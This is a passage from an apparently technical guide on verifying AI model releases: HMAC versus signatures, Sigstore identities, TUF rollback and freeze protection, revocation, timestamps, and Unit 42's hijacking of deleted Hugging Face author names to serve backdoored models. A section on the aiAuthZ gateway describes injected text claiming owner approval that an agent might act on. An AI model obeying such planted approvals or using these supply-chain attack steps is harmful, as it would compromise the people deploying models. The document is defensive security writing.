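2. Each hospital notes the arrival time, checks that Northlake can't yet have published K_10, and stores the statement.
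3. On day 12, Northlake publishes K_10.
4. Each hospital applies F to K_10 ten times and compares the result with the signed K_0. If they match, it derives the tagging key and checks the stored tag.

The check in step 2 has to allow for inaccurate clocks. Let T be the arrival time on the hospital's clock and D the most by which that clock may be behind Northlake's. For a message from interval i and a delay of d intervals, the hospital accepts only if

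```
floor((T + D - T_0) / T_int)  <  i + d
```

where T_0 is the start of interval 0 and T_int is the length of an interval. In this example i is 10 and d is 2, so the left side must be below 12. Let D be five minutes. A statement that arrives at 15:00 on day 10 passes. One that arrives at 23:58 on day 11 fails, because Northlake's clock might already show 00:03 on day 12, when K_10 is public. The hospital should discard it even though it may be genuine. A network delay can thus cost the hospital a genuine message but can't make it accept a forged one.

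All 50 hospitals can check the same tag, and none of them could have forged it before Northlake released the key. Each hospital has to trust its own clock, the source that set it, and Northlake to keep each key secret until the scheduled day. It also needs an authentic copy of K_0. Northlake signs K_0 in this example, so the hospital still needs Northlake's public key.

*TESLA* still wouldn't let the hospital prove authorship to a judge. Perrig and colleagues state that a receiver can know that a stream is authentic but "cannot prove this to a third party". From day 12 onwards the hospital has K_10, so it can write a new statement, tag it and claim that it arrived on day 10. A judge would have to take the hospital's word for the arrival time. An independent timestamp on the statement and tag from before day 12 would show that they existed before the hospital had K_10, but timestamping services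 normally sign their timestamps, so the proof would again depend on a signature.

A more basic obstacle for model releases is that Perrig and colleagues designed *TESLA* for live streams, in which an interval might last a second. A hospital that downloads triage-7b from the hub a month after its release receives a tag whose key has been public for weeks, so it must reject the tag.

### The case for HMAC

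Many uses never require proving authorship to a third party such as a judge, and for these HMAC has advantages. The code is short, and every major programming language includes it. There are no certificates to issue, renew or revoke. The parties do have to exchange secret keys safely, which is easy for one pair but laborious for many. Twenty producers and 50 hospitals would need 1,000 shared keys, one for each producer-hospital pair, while signatures would need 20 key pairs, one per producer.

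The usual argument for HMAC is speed. In 2005, Perrig and colleagues wrote that symmetric cryptography is three to five orders of magnitude more efficient than public-key cryptography. The difference matters for a service that handles many small messages. At 100,000 messages per second, a check that takes a tenth of a millisecond keeps ten processor cores busy, while one that takes a microsecond uses a tenth of a core. The difference doesn't matter for triage-7b, because Northlake signs only one statement every few months and the hospital spends about 40 seconds hashing the model anyway.

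Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, chose HMAC for a system with much more traffic. *aiAuthZ* is a gateway that decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as sending an email or running a command. Each user shares a secret key with the gateway and tags every message to the agent. The tag, which Kodathala calls a signature, covers five items:

- the user's identifier
- the session's identifier
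- the SHA-256 digest of the message
- a random number for one-time use
- the time

The gateway then applies the rules for that user, whatever the agent has read or been told. An attacker who plants the words "the owner has approved this" in a document gains nothing, because the words have no valid tag from the owner.

Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway also has each user's key and could make the tags itself, so its records are proof to the operator but not to an outside adjudicator who distrusts the operator. Suppose an employee denies having told an agent to pay an invoice. The employer runs the gateway, so it could have produced the employee's tag. The gateway also keeps a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, but an employer with full access could rewrite the whole log. Only a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere would reveal the change. For cases like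 this, Kodathala recommends adding a mode in which users sign with private keys.

The paper is less consistent in one of its tables, which lists the log and the gateway's tagged receipts as protection against repudiation. That is true only for people who trust the operator.

Speed is also a weaker reason to choose HMAC than it seems. Kodathala credits HMAC with letting the gateway decide on an action in microseconds, and measured an added delay of at most 0.03 milliseconds for that decision, but didn't time a version with signatures. The calls to the language models took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so users would hardly notice an extra tenth of a millisecond for a signature. The better reason to choose HMAC here is that the operator doesn't have to manage public keys.

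Some people want the recipient of a message to be able to verify who sent it but not prove it to anyone else. This is called *deniable authentication*, and HMAC with a pairwise key provides it without any extra mechanism. Off-the-Record Messaging, a protocol for private chats, also publishes its old authentication keys after use, so that anyone could have forged the transcript of a past conversation. *TESLA* publishes its keys too, but only so that receivers can check the tags.

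Deniability could suit an evaluator who wants to warn the hospital about a suspected flaw in a model before confirming it. With an HMAC tag, the hospital can be sure that the warning is genuine, but it can't prove to anyone else that the evaluator wrote it. The protection is limited, since a newspaper might believe the hospital without cryptographic proof. In a release statement, deniability is a defect, because the hospital wants Northlake to stand by what it wrote.

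The choice between HMAC and signatures therefore depends mainly on who has to be convinced, and whether that person trusts everyone who holds the key.

| Setting | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital approves a model once, and its own servers check the approval at each load | HMAC | The same organisation makes and checks the tag |
| Northlake's training system passes files to its release system | HMAC | Both systems belong to Northlake |
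| Northlake sends statements to one hospital, and neither will need to prove anything to others | HMAC with a pairwise key | The hospital knows that it didn't make the tag |
| The evaluator gives the hospital a confidential early warning | HMAC with a pairwise key | The evaluator wants to be able to deny it |
| A sender broadcasts a fast live stream to receivers who don't trust each other | *TESLA*, or signatures if the receivers can afford them | A group key would let every receiver forge messages |
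| Northlake publishes triage-7b on a public hub | Signature | Northlake can't share a secret with unknown users |
| The evaluator's report reaches the hospital through Northlake | Signature by the evaluator | Northlake must be able to check the report but not write it |
| An employer may have to prove that an employee gave an order to an AI agent | Signature by the employee | With HMAC, the employer could have made the tag |
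| A court or regulator may ask who vouched for the model | Signature with a trusted timestamp | The judge must be able to rule out the hospital and date the statement |

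## How does a verifier decide whose statements to accept?

An attacker who wants to pass off harmful files as triage-7b can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second. They hash their own files, write a statement with "northlake" in the producer field, sign it, and put their public key in the bundle beside the signature. A gate that takes the key from the bundle then computes:

```
Verify(public key, statement, signature) = valid
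```

The attacker supplied all three inputs, so the check was bound to succeed. It shows only that whoever made the key pair also signed the statement. To learn more, the hospital has to contribute two pieces of information of its own:

- *Binding*: which key belongs to which identity ("this key is Northlake's").
- *Authorisation*: which identity may make which kind of claim about which model ("Northlake may release triage-7b").

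Without the binding, the attacker can label any key "Northlake". The gate also needs the authorisation, because otherwise it would accept a release of triage-7b from any party it knows, including a second lab whose transcription model the hospital also uses. CoSAI leaves both decisions to the consumer's deployment policy, which can also include rules about matters the signature doesn't cover, such as a ban on pickle-format models.

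The binding has to start from a *trust root*, a key or certificate that the gate accepts without further proof because the hospital's own staff installed it. An attacker who can add a trust root or edit the policy can get the gate to accept their statements without forging anything.

### Four ways to link a key to an identity

| Method | What the hospital stores | Who else could make a false statement pass | When Northlake changes its key |
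|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned public key | Northlake's public key | Nobody, unless they steal the private key | The hospital must install the new key |
| Certificate chain | The root authority's certificate and Northlake's name | Any authority under that root | Northlake gets a new certificate |
| Sigstore | Sigstore's trust roots, Northlake's account and its login provider | The login provider or Sigstore's certificate authority | Every signature has a new key anyway |
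| HMAC key identifier | The shared key, filed under the identifier | Anyone at the hospital who can read the key | Both sides must exchange a new secret |

To *pin* a public key, the hospital gets it from Northlake by a route that avoids the hub, for example as an annex to their contract. Red Hat calls this a raw key because it comes without a certificate or other metadata. The method involves no third party, but changing keys is awkward. If somebody steals the private key, Northlake has to notify every hospital, and any that misses the message will keep accepting forgeries.

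With a *certificate chain*, a root authority signs the certificate of an intermediate authority, which signs a certificate for Northlake's key. The hospital stores only the root certificate and follows the signatures down. A valid chain shows only that the authority issued a certificate to somebody, so if the gate doesn't also check that the certificate names Northlake, anyone with a certificate from the same authority can release triage-7b. Even with that check, the hospital relies on every authority under the root not to certify anyone else as "Northlake". The owner of a key chooses the name in a self-signed certificate, so the hospital should ignore that name and treat the certificate as a pinned key.

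For *HMAC*, the hospital keeps a registry of shared keys:

```
key id         key    identity     may claim
northlake-1    K1     northlake    release of triage-7b
scanner-1      K2     scanner      malware scan of triage-7b
```

The gate uses the identifier in a statement to find the right row in the registry. An attacker can also write `northlake-1`, but can't compute the tag without K1. Like Modelstamp, the gate should reject unknown identifiers. It should also never fetch a key from a location that the statement supplies. Each row also limits which claims the gate accepts under its key, so someone who steals K2 can forge scans but not releases. The registry has to stay secret, whereas a list of pinned public keys only needs protection against changes.

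### Sigstore: signing with a login

Sigstore lets Northlake sign without keeping a private key. Sigstore recommends the method as the default for every machine-learning pipeline. It works in six steps:

1. Northlake's release account logs in to an *identity provider*, such as Google or GitHub, through the login protocol OpenID Connect (OIDC). The provider returns a signed token that names the account.
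2. The signing software generates a new key pair.
3. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the key to the account.
4. The software signs the statement and discards the private key.
5. It records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, and receives a proof that the log contains the entry.
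6. Northlake uploads the model with the signature, the certificate and the proof.

The certificate lasts around ten minutes, according to the consultancy Improving, so a thief has little time to steal a useful key. But a thief who breaks into the release account can keep requesting new certificates, so Northlake has to guard the account as carefully as it would a long-lived key.

The hospital's trust roots in this method are Fulcio's root certificate and Rekor's public key. Sigstore distributes both through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for secure software updates. Fulcio issues certificates to anyone who can log in, including attackers. A valid Fulcio certificate is therefore no evidence that the signer is Northlake, and the hospital has to specify whom it expects:

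```
model_signing verify sigstore --signature model.sig \
    --identity "release@northlake.example" \
    --identity_provider "$PROVIDER" triage-7b
```

Here `$PROVIDER` is the address of the login service. The command requires both values because an account name is only as reliable as the checks made by the provider that issued it. If the gate compared only the email address, and one provider let users enter an address without confirming it, an attacker could open an account there as `release@northlake.example` and get a genuine Fulcio certificate for that address. Even with a careful provider, a former employee might still have a GitHub account under a Northlake address years after Northlake closed the mailbox. By naming the provider, the hospital relies on one company's account checks instead of those of the weakest provider on the list.

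Sigstore's *OIDC Verification Cheat Sheet* gives values for GitHub, GitLab, Google and Microsoft, and Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* uses the same pair of options for container images. The exception is Sigstore's Python client, which has a special command for signatures from GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. The provider is preset, so the user gives only the identity, the repository or both. If Northlake kept a test workflow and its release workflow in one repository, checking the repository alone wouldn't distinguish them.

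If users don't know which values to expect, the cheat sheet advises them to search the project's README, documentation or website. That is risky when the README is hosted on the hub with the model. The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter copied an entire model card, and an attacker who can edit a card can put their own signing identity in it. The hospital should get the values from its contract or from a website that Northlake controls.

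### A policy for the hospital

The hospital can now write a policy that lists who may make which claims. In the earlier statement for version 2.3, Northlake ran the malware scan itself, but this policy requires the scan to come from a separate scanning service.

| Claim about triage-7b | Accepted account | Login provider |
|---|---|---|
| Release: the files have root digest R | `release@northlake.example` | P1 |
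| Evaluation of R | `reports@evaluator.example` | P2 |
| Malware scan of R | `scans@scanner.example` | P3 |

The gate rejects everything that no row allows, and loads the model only when it has an acceptable attestation for every row. Suppose it receives these three attestations, all with valid signatures:

| Attestation | Signer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Release of triage-7b 2.3 with digest R | `release@northlake.example`, through P1 | Accept, because the first row allows it |
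| Evaluation of R with an excellent score | `release@northlake.example`, through P1 | Reject, because Northlake may not evaluate its own model |
| Release of triage-7b 2.4 | `release@northlake.example`, through P2 | Reject, because the account comes from the wrong provider |

In the second case the gate recognizes the signer, and the signature and digest are both correct. A gate that used a single list of trusted parties would have accepted the evaluation. The score may be honest, and the hospital can keep the document as Northlake's opinion of its own model, but the second row stays empty and the gate doesn't load triage-7b. The gate must base this decision on the account in the certificate, because Northlake could have written "evaluator" in the report's author field.

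The hospital also needs to choose the evaluator for itself. If it took the evaluator's account from Northlake's statement, Northlake could open an account under an invented company name and use it to sign a glowing report.

Separating the roles means that a thief who controls the release account can't get harmful files past the gate with that account alone. CoSAI makes a similar argument about attackers who want to hide their involvement, since they must compromise several parties. How much this helps depends on how independent the parties are. Suppose each of the three accounts has a 1% chance of compromise in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance of losing all three is

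```
0.01 x 0.01 x 0.01 = 0.000001
```

or one in a million. If all three accounts used the same login provider, and attackers had a 0.1% chance of breaking into that provider, the chance would be at least one in a thousand. The policy therefore has more value with three different providers than with one. It doesn't make the evaluator financially independent, since Northlake may be paying for the report.

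### When a name changes hands

In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that software that identifies a model by name alone can download files from someone other than the original author. Models on Hugging Face have names of the form `Author/ModelName`. When an author deleted their account, anyone could register the author name. The new owner could then create a model under the old model name, and every program that still requested that name would download the new files.

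The danger is harder to notice if the author transferred the model to another account before deleting the original one. Suppose a larger company buys Northlake, moves triage-7b to its own account and deletes Northlake's. Hugging Face redirects requests for `Northlake/triage-7b` to the new location, so users notice no change. But if an attacker registers the name `Northlake` and uploads a model called triage-7b, the redirect stops and those requests return the attacker's model. After a plain deletion, users would see an error until the attacker uploaded a replacement.

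Unit 42 tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Vertex AI offered models from Hugging Face and put a green check mark beside those that Google had verified as deployable. Some of the marked models were listed under author names that no longer existed on Hugging Face. The researchers registered one of these names, recreated the model and hid code in it that opened a connection to their own servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container running it, which had limited scope within Google's cloud. The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the *endpoint*, the service that runs the model. This gave them initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They later removed the harmful code from both models.

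They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names that anyone could re-register, sometimes only in a default setting or an example notebook. Kaggle's catalogue also contained vulnerable models. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared and blocking their deployment. This still leaves a gap of up to a day between scans, and it protects only Vertex AI's users. Unit 42 considers the underlying problem unsolved.

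Google's check mark belonged to a name, so it stayed in place when the files behind the name changed. A digest or a signer would have given a different result:

| What the hospital's software specifies | Attacker's model under the old name | Genuine update by Northlake |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | Loads | Loads |
| Name and root digest R | Rejected | Rejected until the hospital approves the new digest |
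| Name and expected signer | Rejected | Loads |

Unit 42 recommends pinning the Git commit, which works much like pinning R. The sample command uses a 16-digit commit identifier. The full 40 digits are safer, because an attacker could find another commit with the same first 16 digits after about 2^64 attempts, a large computation but one within reach of a state. Neither pin restores a deleted model, so Unit 42 also advises keeping a scanned copy in storage the organisation controls.

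### Accounts, and hubs that sign for them

Pinning the signer works only if the signer's identity can't change hands in the same way. If a signing certificate identified Northlake by its Hugging Face account name and Northlake abandoned that name, whoever registered it next could make signatures that passed the hospital's check. A permanent account number that the hub never reassigns would prevent this. Email addresses have a similar weakness. If Northlake closed and let its domain lapse, a buyer could receive mail for `release@northlake.example` and perhaps take over the login account.

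An account identity also doesn't show that the account belongs to the organisation its name suggests. Anyone can register `northlake-ai` if the name is free. The login provider confirms only that someone controls the account, so the hospital has to check with Northlake whether the account is theirs.

These limits matter more when the hub signs on the uploader's behalf, as in the Kaggle prototype. In OpenSSF's description, the hub acts as the identity provider for its own users. It obtains a short-lived certificate in the uploader's name and stores the signature beside the model. The hub's access controls determine who may sign for an organisation. This is a serious advantage for adoption because producers tend not to sign models when it takes extra work, and here it takes none.

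In exchange, the hospital has to trust the hub with almost everything. If the hub signs, an attacker who breaks into it can issue a token for Northlake's account and sign whatever they like, whereas they couldn't make a valid signature on altered files if Northlake signed its own. The hub's signature still protects against changes between the hub and the hospital. OpenSSF concludes that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or from a spoofed account, but that holds only if the hub has properly checked who controls its Meta account. The hospital should verify signatures on its own computer rather than in the hub-hosted notebook that OpenSSF describes, because a compromised hub could tamper with the notebook too.

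Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, analysed 5.87 billion public Git commits and found signatures on 17.59% of them. GitHub uses its own key to sign changes people make through its website, and that key was linked to 30.4 million author names. After merging names that seemed to belong to the same person, Mockus counted 62.6 million authors. About half of them (50.3%) had signatures only from a platform's key, while 0.74% had used a personal one. Counting signed authors would therefore greatly overestimate how many people control a signing key.

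Personal keys were also hard to trace to people. Mockus looked up 398 of them, chosen at random, on a public key server. The server had 78, and only 39 of those listed an email address that matched the author's. Without a matching address, a stranger can't easily confirm whose key it is. Such a key isn't necessarily fake, since people change addresses and many never publish their keys.

Hub signing also comes too late to detect changes made before upload. CoSAI points out that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing as early as possible, with a second attestation at publication. Northlake could sign triage-7b when training ends, and the hub could add its own statement that Northlake's account uploaded files with digest R. The hospital would then require Northlake's signature and treat the hub's as supporting evidence.

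### How an owner notices misuse

The hospital can't tell from a signature whether Northlake or a thief used the account, but Northlake can if it knows the signature exists. A transparency log lets Northlake find signatures made with its account.

The log stores its entries as the leaves of a Merkle tree, and its operator regularly signs the current root together with the number of entries. This allows two kinds of proof. An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For a log with a billion entries, it takes about 30 digests, or 960 bytes. A *consistency proof* shows that a newer tree contains all the entries of an older one, unchanged and in the same order, so the operator can't delete or rewrite an entry without being detected.

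Northlake runs a *monitor*, a program that repeats the following steps every few minutes:

1. Download the new entries and the latest signed root.
2. Check that the new tree is consistent with the previous one.
3. Pick out every entry whose certificate names a Northlake account, whichever login provider issued it.
4. Compare the digests in those entries with Northlake's own list of releases.
5. Raise an alarm if an entry isn't on the list.

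Suppose a thief signs a false version 2.4. The hospital's gate requires an inclusion proof, so the thief has to put the signature in the log, where the monitor finds it minutes later. If the gate didn't require the proof, the thief would leave the signature out of the log and Northlake would never see it.

An insider with access to the account can sign and release a false model, and the log only makes it likely that someone will find out. Sigstore therefore overstates the log's protection when it presents it as a safeguard that keeps a dishonest employee from passing off models as the company's own. A hospital that installs new versions within minutes may load the false one before Northlake raises the alarm. The hospital could wait a day after the log entry appears before installing a version, but it would then get urgent fixes a day late. Northlake should also prevent people who can sign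 from editing the list of releases, or the insider will add the false version to it.

A dishonest log operator could show the hospital a tree that contains the false entry and show Northlake one that doesn't. Each tree would look consistent on its own. To catch this, hospitals, producers and independent observers have to compare the signed roots they receive. Two different signed roots for the same tree size prove that the operator cheated.

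Anyone can read a public log and see which account signed and when, so competitors might learn about a new version of triage-7b before Northlake announces it.

### One signature, two keys

Unforgeability means that an attacker can't make a new signature that verifies under Northlake's public key. It doesn't guarantee that a signature verifies under only one key. An attacker may still be able to take an existing signature by Northlake and construct a different public key under which it also verifies. Cryptographers call this *duplicate-signature key selection*.

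Ayer (2015), in *Duplicate Signature Key Selection Attack in Let's Encrypt*, explains how it works for RSA, a common signature scheme. An RSA public key consists of two numbers, n and e. A signature s on a message m is valid if

```
s^e mod n = m
```

The attacker has Northlake's signature s and wants it to be valid for their own message, represented by m (in practice, a padded hash of the message), so they choose e = 1 and n = s − m. With the toy numbers s = 50 and m = 12, n is 38. Dividing 50 by 38 leaves a remainder of 12, which equals m, so the signature is valid. A strict program would reject the signature because it is larger than n, but the Go programming language's standard library accepted such keys at the time. A more elaborate method produces keys that every RSA program accepts.

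Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for websites, used a protocol with this weakness. To prove control of a domain, an applicant signed a message with their account key and published the signature in the domain's public records. Let's Encrypt checked that the signature was valid and matched the published one. If the domain's owner had already published a signature, an attacker could construct an account key that made this signature valid for the attacker's own message, and so obtain a certificate for the owner's domain.

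Ayer reported the flaw on 11 August 2015, before browsers trusted Let's Encrypt's certificates. In *Signature misuse vulnerability in draft-barnes-acme-04*, he proposed publishing the account's public key or its hash instead of the signature. The new design did this and added a random token, and Let's Encrypt switched off the old method that November. A hospital that relied on the old method for website certificates would have been exposed through its certificate authority, even if it checked the chain carefully.

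The same trick could affect model attestations. Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues (2021), in *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures*, distinguish two variants:

- The attacker keeps the message and changes only the key. A rival lab could take Northlake's signed statement, construct a key that fits the signature, and claim to have released triage-7b itself. If the signed bytes name Northlake as the producer, the claim fails, because the rival's key doesn't belong to the producer in the statement.
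- The attacker changes the message as well, and can then put in any name. This is dangerous if someone uses the signature value as an identifier, for example in a public list of approved signatures. The attacker's statement would have a signature that is on the list.

The signed bytes should therefore include the signer's public key as well as the name. In the RSA example, m would then depend on n, but the attacker needs m to compute n. *Key Substitution in the Symbolic Analysis of Cryptographic Protocols (extended version)* (2007) reports that earlier researchers had found the weakness in RSA, DSA, ECDSA and ElGamal, and that signing the public key along with the message would fix all four, though few systems did so.

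Including the key isn't quite enough if a scheme has *weak keys*, such as a key under which every signature is valid. Cremers and colleagues therefore also attach the hash to the signature:

```
h         = H(statement, public key)
signature = ( Sign(private key, h), h )
```

The verifier recomputes the hash h and compares it with the attached value, so a weak key can't make the signature valid for another statement. Attaching h adds 32 bytes with SHA-256. The construction also stops a dishonest producer from preparing an ECDSA key for which one signature is valid for two statements. With such a key, Northlake could sign a strong safety claim and later insist to a judge that it had signed the other statement.

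Newer schemes don't always avoid the problem. Of the post-quantum schemes that Cremers and colleagues examined, CRYSTALS-Dilithium ties each signature to one key, but the version of FALCON they studied does not. The widely used libsodium version of Ed25519 also ties each signature to one key.

Substituted keys pose little risk to the hospital's gate, because it accepts only signers listed in its policy. The risk is greater for a hub or public registry that lets anyone enrol a key. Such a service should identify each attestation by a digest of the statement and public key together, rather than by its signature alone.

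## How does a verifier know that a statement is still current?

Northlake's genuine statement for an old version satisfies the hospital's policy on identities just as well as the statement for a new one. Checking a signature takes a public key, a statement and a signature, none of which changes over time, so the result will be the same in ten years as it is today. An HMAC tag doesn't expire either, which is why Modelstamp accepted an older tagged file in Dhekne's test. An expiry date in the statement has no effect unless the gate compares it with the current time.

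An attacker who controls the hub can therefore present an old attestation that is still cryptographically valid, which is a *replay*. The Update Framework's *Security*, a page by the project behind the update system that Sigstore uses, describes two attacks of this kind on software updates:

- In a *rollback*, the attacker presents files older than those the client has already seen. For example, the hospital runs version 2.3, and the hub gives it 2.2 when it sets up another server.
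- In a *freeze*, the attacker keeps presenting files that the client has already seen. The hospital runs 2.2, and the hub goes on offering 2.2 after Northlake has released 2.3.

An attacker could also replay old evidence, such as last year's clean malware scan for files in which a newer scan has found malware.

The Update Framework aims to let a client recognise when updates may exist that it hasn't been able to obtain. No check can force the hub to hand over version 2.3, but the hospital then knows it has a problem and can phone Northlake.

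### Version 2.2 on 10 May

Suppose Northlake had released both versions earlier in the year than the sample statement says:

- *1 March:* Northlake signs the statement for version 2.2, which expires after 90 days, on 30 May.
- *1 April:* Northlake finds that version 2.2 underestimates the urgency of some heart attacks.
- *1 May:* Northlake signs version 2.3, which fixes the flaw, and withdraws 2.2.
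- *10 May:* An attacker who controls the hub serves version 2.2 with its genuine statement.

The signature is valid, the files match the statement, and the statement expires in 20 days. Whether the gate loads version 2.2 depends on what else it checks.

| Additional check | Gate that has already loaded 2.3 | New gate with no memory | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Accepts until 30 May | Accepts until 30 May | A correct clock |
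| Stored minimum version | Rejects | Accepts | Reliable storage |
| Signed pointer to the latest version, valid for one day | Rejects | Rejects | A correct clock and an online signer |
| Revocation list | Rejects if the list is recent enough | Rejects if the list is recent enough | A way to get the current list |
| Challenge nonce, sent to Northlake with a question about the current version | Rejects | Rejects | An online signer that answers every request |
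| Trusted timestamp on the signature | Accepts | Accepts | A timestamping service |
| Proof of inclusion in a transparency log | Accepts | Accepts | A log |

A gate that has only received version 2.2 gets the same results as a new gate. The last two checks have other uses, but they don't detect this attack.

### Expiry dates and clocks

An expiry date limits how long an attacker can use an old statement. In the example, version 2.2 remains usable for 29 days after Northlake replaces it. If Northlake had set the statement to expire after seven days and stopped renewing it on 1 May, the attacker would have had a week at most.

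Shorter lifetimes require more work. Northlake would have to sign a new statement every week for every version it supports, even when nothing had changed. It would be tempted to move its release key from a safe to an online server, where attackers could reach it more easily. And if a hospital missed a renewal, its gate would refuse a good model.

An expiry check is only as reliable as the clock it uses. An attacker who can set the gate's clock back to April can make any statement from April look current. Clocks are also often wrong without an attack, and the specification of The Update Framework (TUF) still lists incorrect clocks as an open question. TUF does record the time once, at the start of an update, and use it for every expiry check, so a statement that expires while the hospital is downloading the 14 GB of triage-7b still passes.

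### A stored minimum version

The gate can detect a rollback without a clock if it stores the highest version it has accepted. After loading 2.3, it rejects anything lower. It must compare each part of the version as a number, because in alphabetical order 2.10 comes before 2.9. It should update the stored version only after verifying the statement, or anyone could block future updates with an unsigned statement for version 9999.

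An attacker who has stolen a signing key can sign a statement with a very high version number, such as 9999. Once the verifier has stored that number, it rejects genuine updates with lower numbers as rollbacks. The Update Framework (TUF) calls this a *fast-forward attack* and lets clients recover by deleting their stored version information when the project replaces the affected keys.

If version 2.3 turned out to be worse than 2.2, Northlake might want hospitals to go back to 2.2, but a strict minimum version number would prevent that. TUF avoids this problem by giving each signed metadata file its own counter, separate from the version of the software. Northlake could number its statements the same way. If statement 14 released version 2.3, statement 15 could release the files of 2.2 again, and the gate would accept it because 15 is higher than 14.

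The stored number has to survive restarts. If the hospital restores the gate from a backup made in April, the gate loses its record of version 2.3. A cluster that starts new servers on demand keeps creating gates with no stored number, so the servers should share one stored minimum. For a first installation, the hospital can get the current version number from Northlake in the same secure way it gets the public key.

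Expired records are still useful. VMware describes a test for TUF clients in which the stored file has expired, and the client must still use it to detect a rollback. The file no longer shows which version is current, but it shows that a version newer than the one being offered existed.

A verifier can mishandle this memory. According to Vulners' *CVE-2025-2888*, the TUF client tough could store the wrong data during a rollback and then fail to install the next update until someone cleared its cache.

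### A short-lived pointer to the latest version

A new gate needs information from outside. Northlake can provide it by signing a small file every day that names the current release:

```
model:      triage-7b
statement:  digest of the statement for 2.3
counter:    131
expires:    11 May, 12:00
```

Northlake's release key can stay offline, because a different key signs this pointer. The Update Framework uses the same idea, with four main roles:

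| Role | What it signs | Where its key should be |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all four roles | Offline |
| Targets | The digests and sizes of the files | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets files | Offline |
| Timestamp | The version number and usually the digest of the current snapshot file | Online, in an automated process |

The client begins with a root file it already trusts. It fetches any newer root files one at a time, and accepts each only if it has valid signatures from enough keys in both the old and the new file. It then fetches the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order. It checks each file's signatures and expiry date, and confirms that no version number has gone down. Finally, it downloads the software and compares it with the digests in the targets file.

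On 10 May, the attacker can't get version 2.2 past a gate that follows this procedure. If the hub serves the current timestamp file, the chain leads to version 2.3. If it serves the file from 30 April, the gate finds that the file has expired and reports a possible freeze attack. If it serves nothing, the gate can't complete the update and reports the failure. Northlake must remove 2.2 from the targets file when it withdraws the version, because TUF protects the list of available files but the application chooses among them.

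A thief who steals the timestamp key can keep signing pointers to an old snapshot, which the timestamp role should prevent. Gates that have received a newer snapshot will reject the old one, but a new gate will accept it until the snapshot file expires. The Update Framework describes the risk to clients from a stolen timestamp key as minimal, which is right about false files, since the thief can't sign a new targets file.

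Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular signatures "heartbeats" and "by far the most controversial part of TUF", because they address a fairly narrow threat. The threat matters to a hospital whose old model misjudges heart attacks, but if Northlake's online signer fails for more than a day, every gate that requires a current pointer stops loading triage-7b. A pointer that lasts three days would stay valid through a weekend outage, but it would also give an attacker three days instead of one to pass off an old model as current.

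### Revocation

A *revocation list* is a signed list of statements, versions or keys that the producer has withdrawn. It lets the hospital distinguish an old version from a dangerous one. Suppose the hospital has tested version 2.1 on its own patient records and wants to keep it. A gate that loads only the latest version would force the hospital to switch, but a gate that checks a revocation list could keep loading 2.1 and reject 2.2 if the producer had withdrawn it.

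The list can be out of date too. An attacker who controls the hub can serve the April list, which doesn't include version 2.2. The list therefore needs its own expiry date, set soon after it is issued, and the gate must refuse to load the model if it has no current list. If the gate treated a missing list as an empty one, the attacker could get version 2.2 loaded by blocking the list's download.

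TUF withdraws trust by leaving an entry out of the next signed file. An attacker can't restore the entry, but can keep serving the previous file. The Update Framework acknowledges that someone who controls the repository can withhold a new root file, and that the attack ends only when the old one expires. Suppose a thief steals Northlake's timestamp key and also controls the hub. Northlake replaces the key in a new root file, but gates that never receive the file continue to trust the stolen key. A root file that lasts a year is convenient for Northlake, but it can leave those gates exposed for up to a year.

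When a key is revoked, a verifier also has to decide whether to accept signatures dated before the revocation. If someone steals Northlake's release key on 5 April, the statement from 1 March is still genuine, but the thief can sign a false one and date it 1 March too.

### Trusted timestamps, certificates and logs

A *trusted timestamp* solves this problem by having an independent service supply the date. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001; RFC 3161) specifies the requests and responses for obtaining one. Northlake hashes its signature and sends the digest to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the digest and the time. The authority never sees the statement. If the token for version 2.2 is dated 1 March, the hospital can keep accepting the signature after the theft on 5 April. It should reject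 any signature made with that key that lacks a token dated before the theft.

The token gives only the latest date on which Northlake could have signed the statement. As Brömme points out, an external record of this kind doesn't establish exactly when someone created the data. For example, Northlake could have signed the statement in January and requested the token in March. The hospital also has to trust the authority not to backdate tokens.

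Short-lived certificates depend on trusted time as well. Sigstore's ten-minute certificate for version 2.2 expired on 1 March, shortly after Northlake signed. A gate that required an unexpired certificate on 10 May would reject every model. Instead, it must check that the signature existed while the certificate was valid:

```
start of certificate  <=  trusted time  <=  end of certificate
```

The trusted time can come from a transparency log entry or a timestamp token. If the gate used the statement's own date instead, someone who recovered Northlake's discarded private key in May could sign a false statement, date it 1 March and pass the check. The ten-minute limit applies only to the key. Once the trusted time shows that a signature was made within those ten minutes, the signature remains valid for years, so a short-lived certificate does not protect against rollback.

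A log entry doesn't show that a version is current either. The entry for version 2.2 stays in the log after Northlake adds 2.3, so the attacker can attach a genuine proof of inclusion to 2.2. To check for a newer entry, the gate would have to search the latest copy of the whole log, as Northlake's monitor does. Even that search would reveal a withdrawal only if Northlake had logged it.

### Nonces and epochs

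The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, deals with hardware attestation, but its discussion of freshness applies to any signed claim. It describes three approaches, of which the first is a signed timestamp checked against a synchronised clock. The second is a *nonce*, an unpredictable value that the verifier sends and the signer includes in its answer. The hospital could use one like this:

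1. The gate generates 32 random bytes and sends them to Northlake with the question "Which version of triage-7b is current?"
2. Northlake's server signs an answer containing those bytes, the version number 2.3 and the digest of its statement.
3. The gate checks the signature, compares the bytes with the ones it sent, and then discards them so that no one can use them again.

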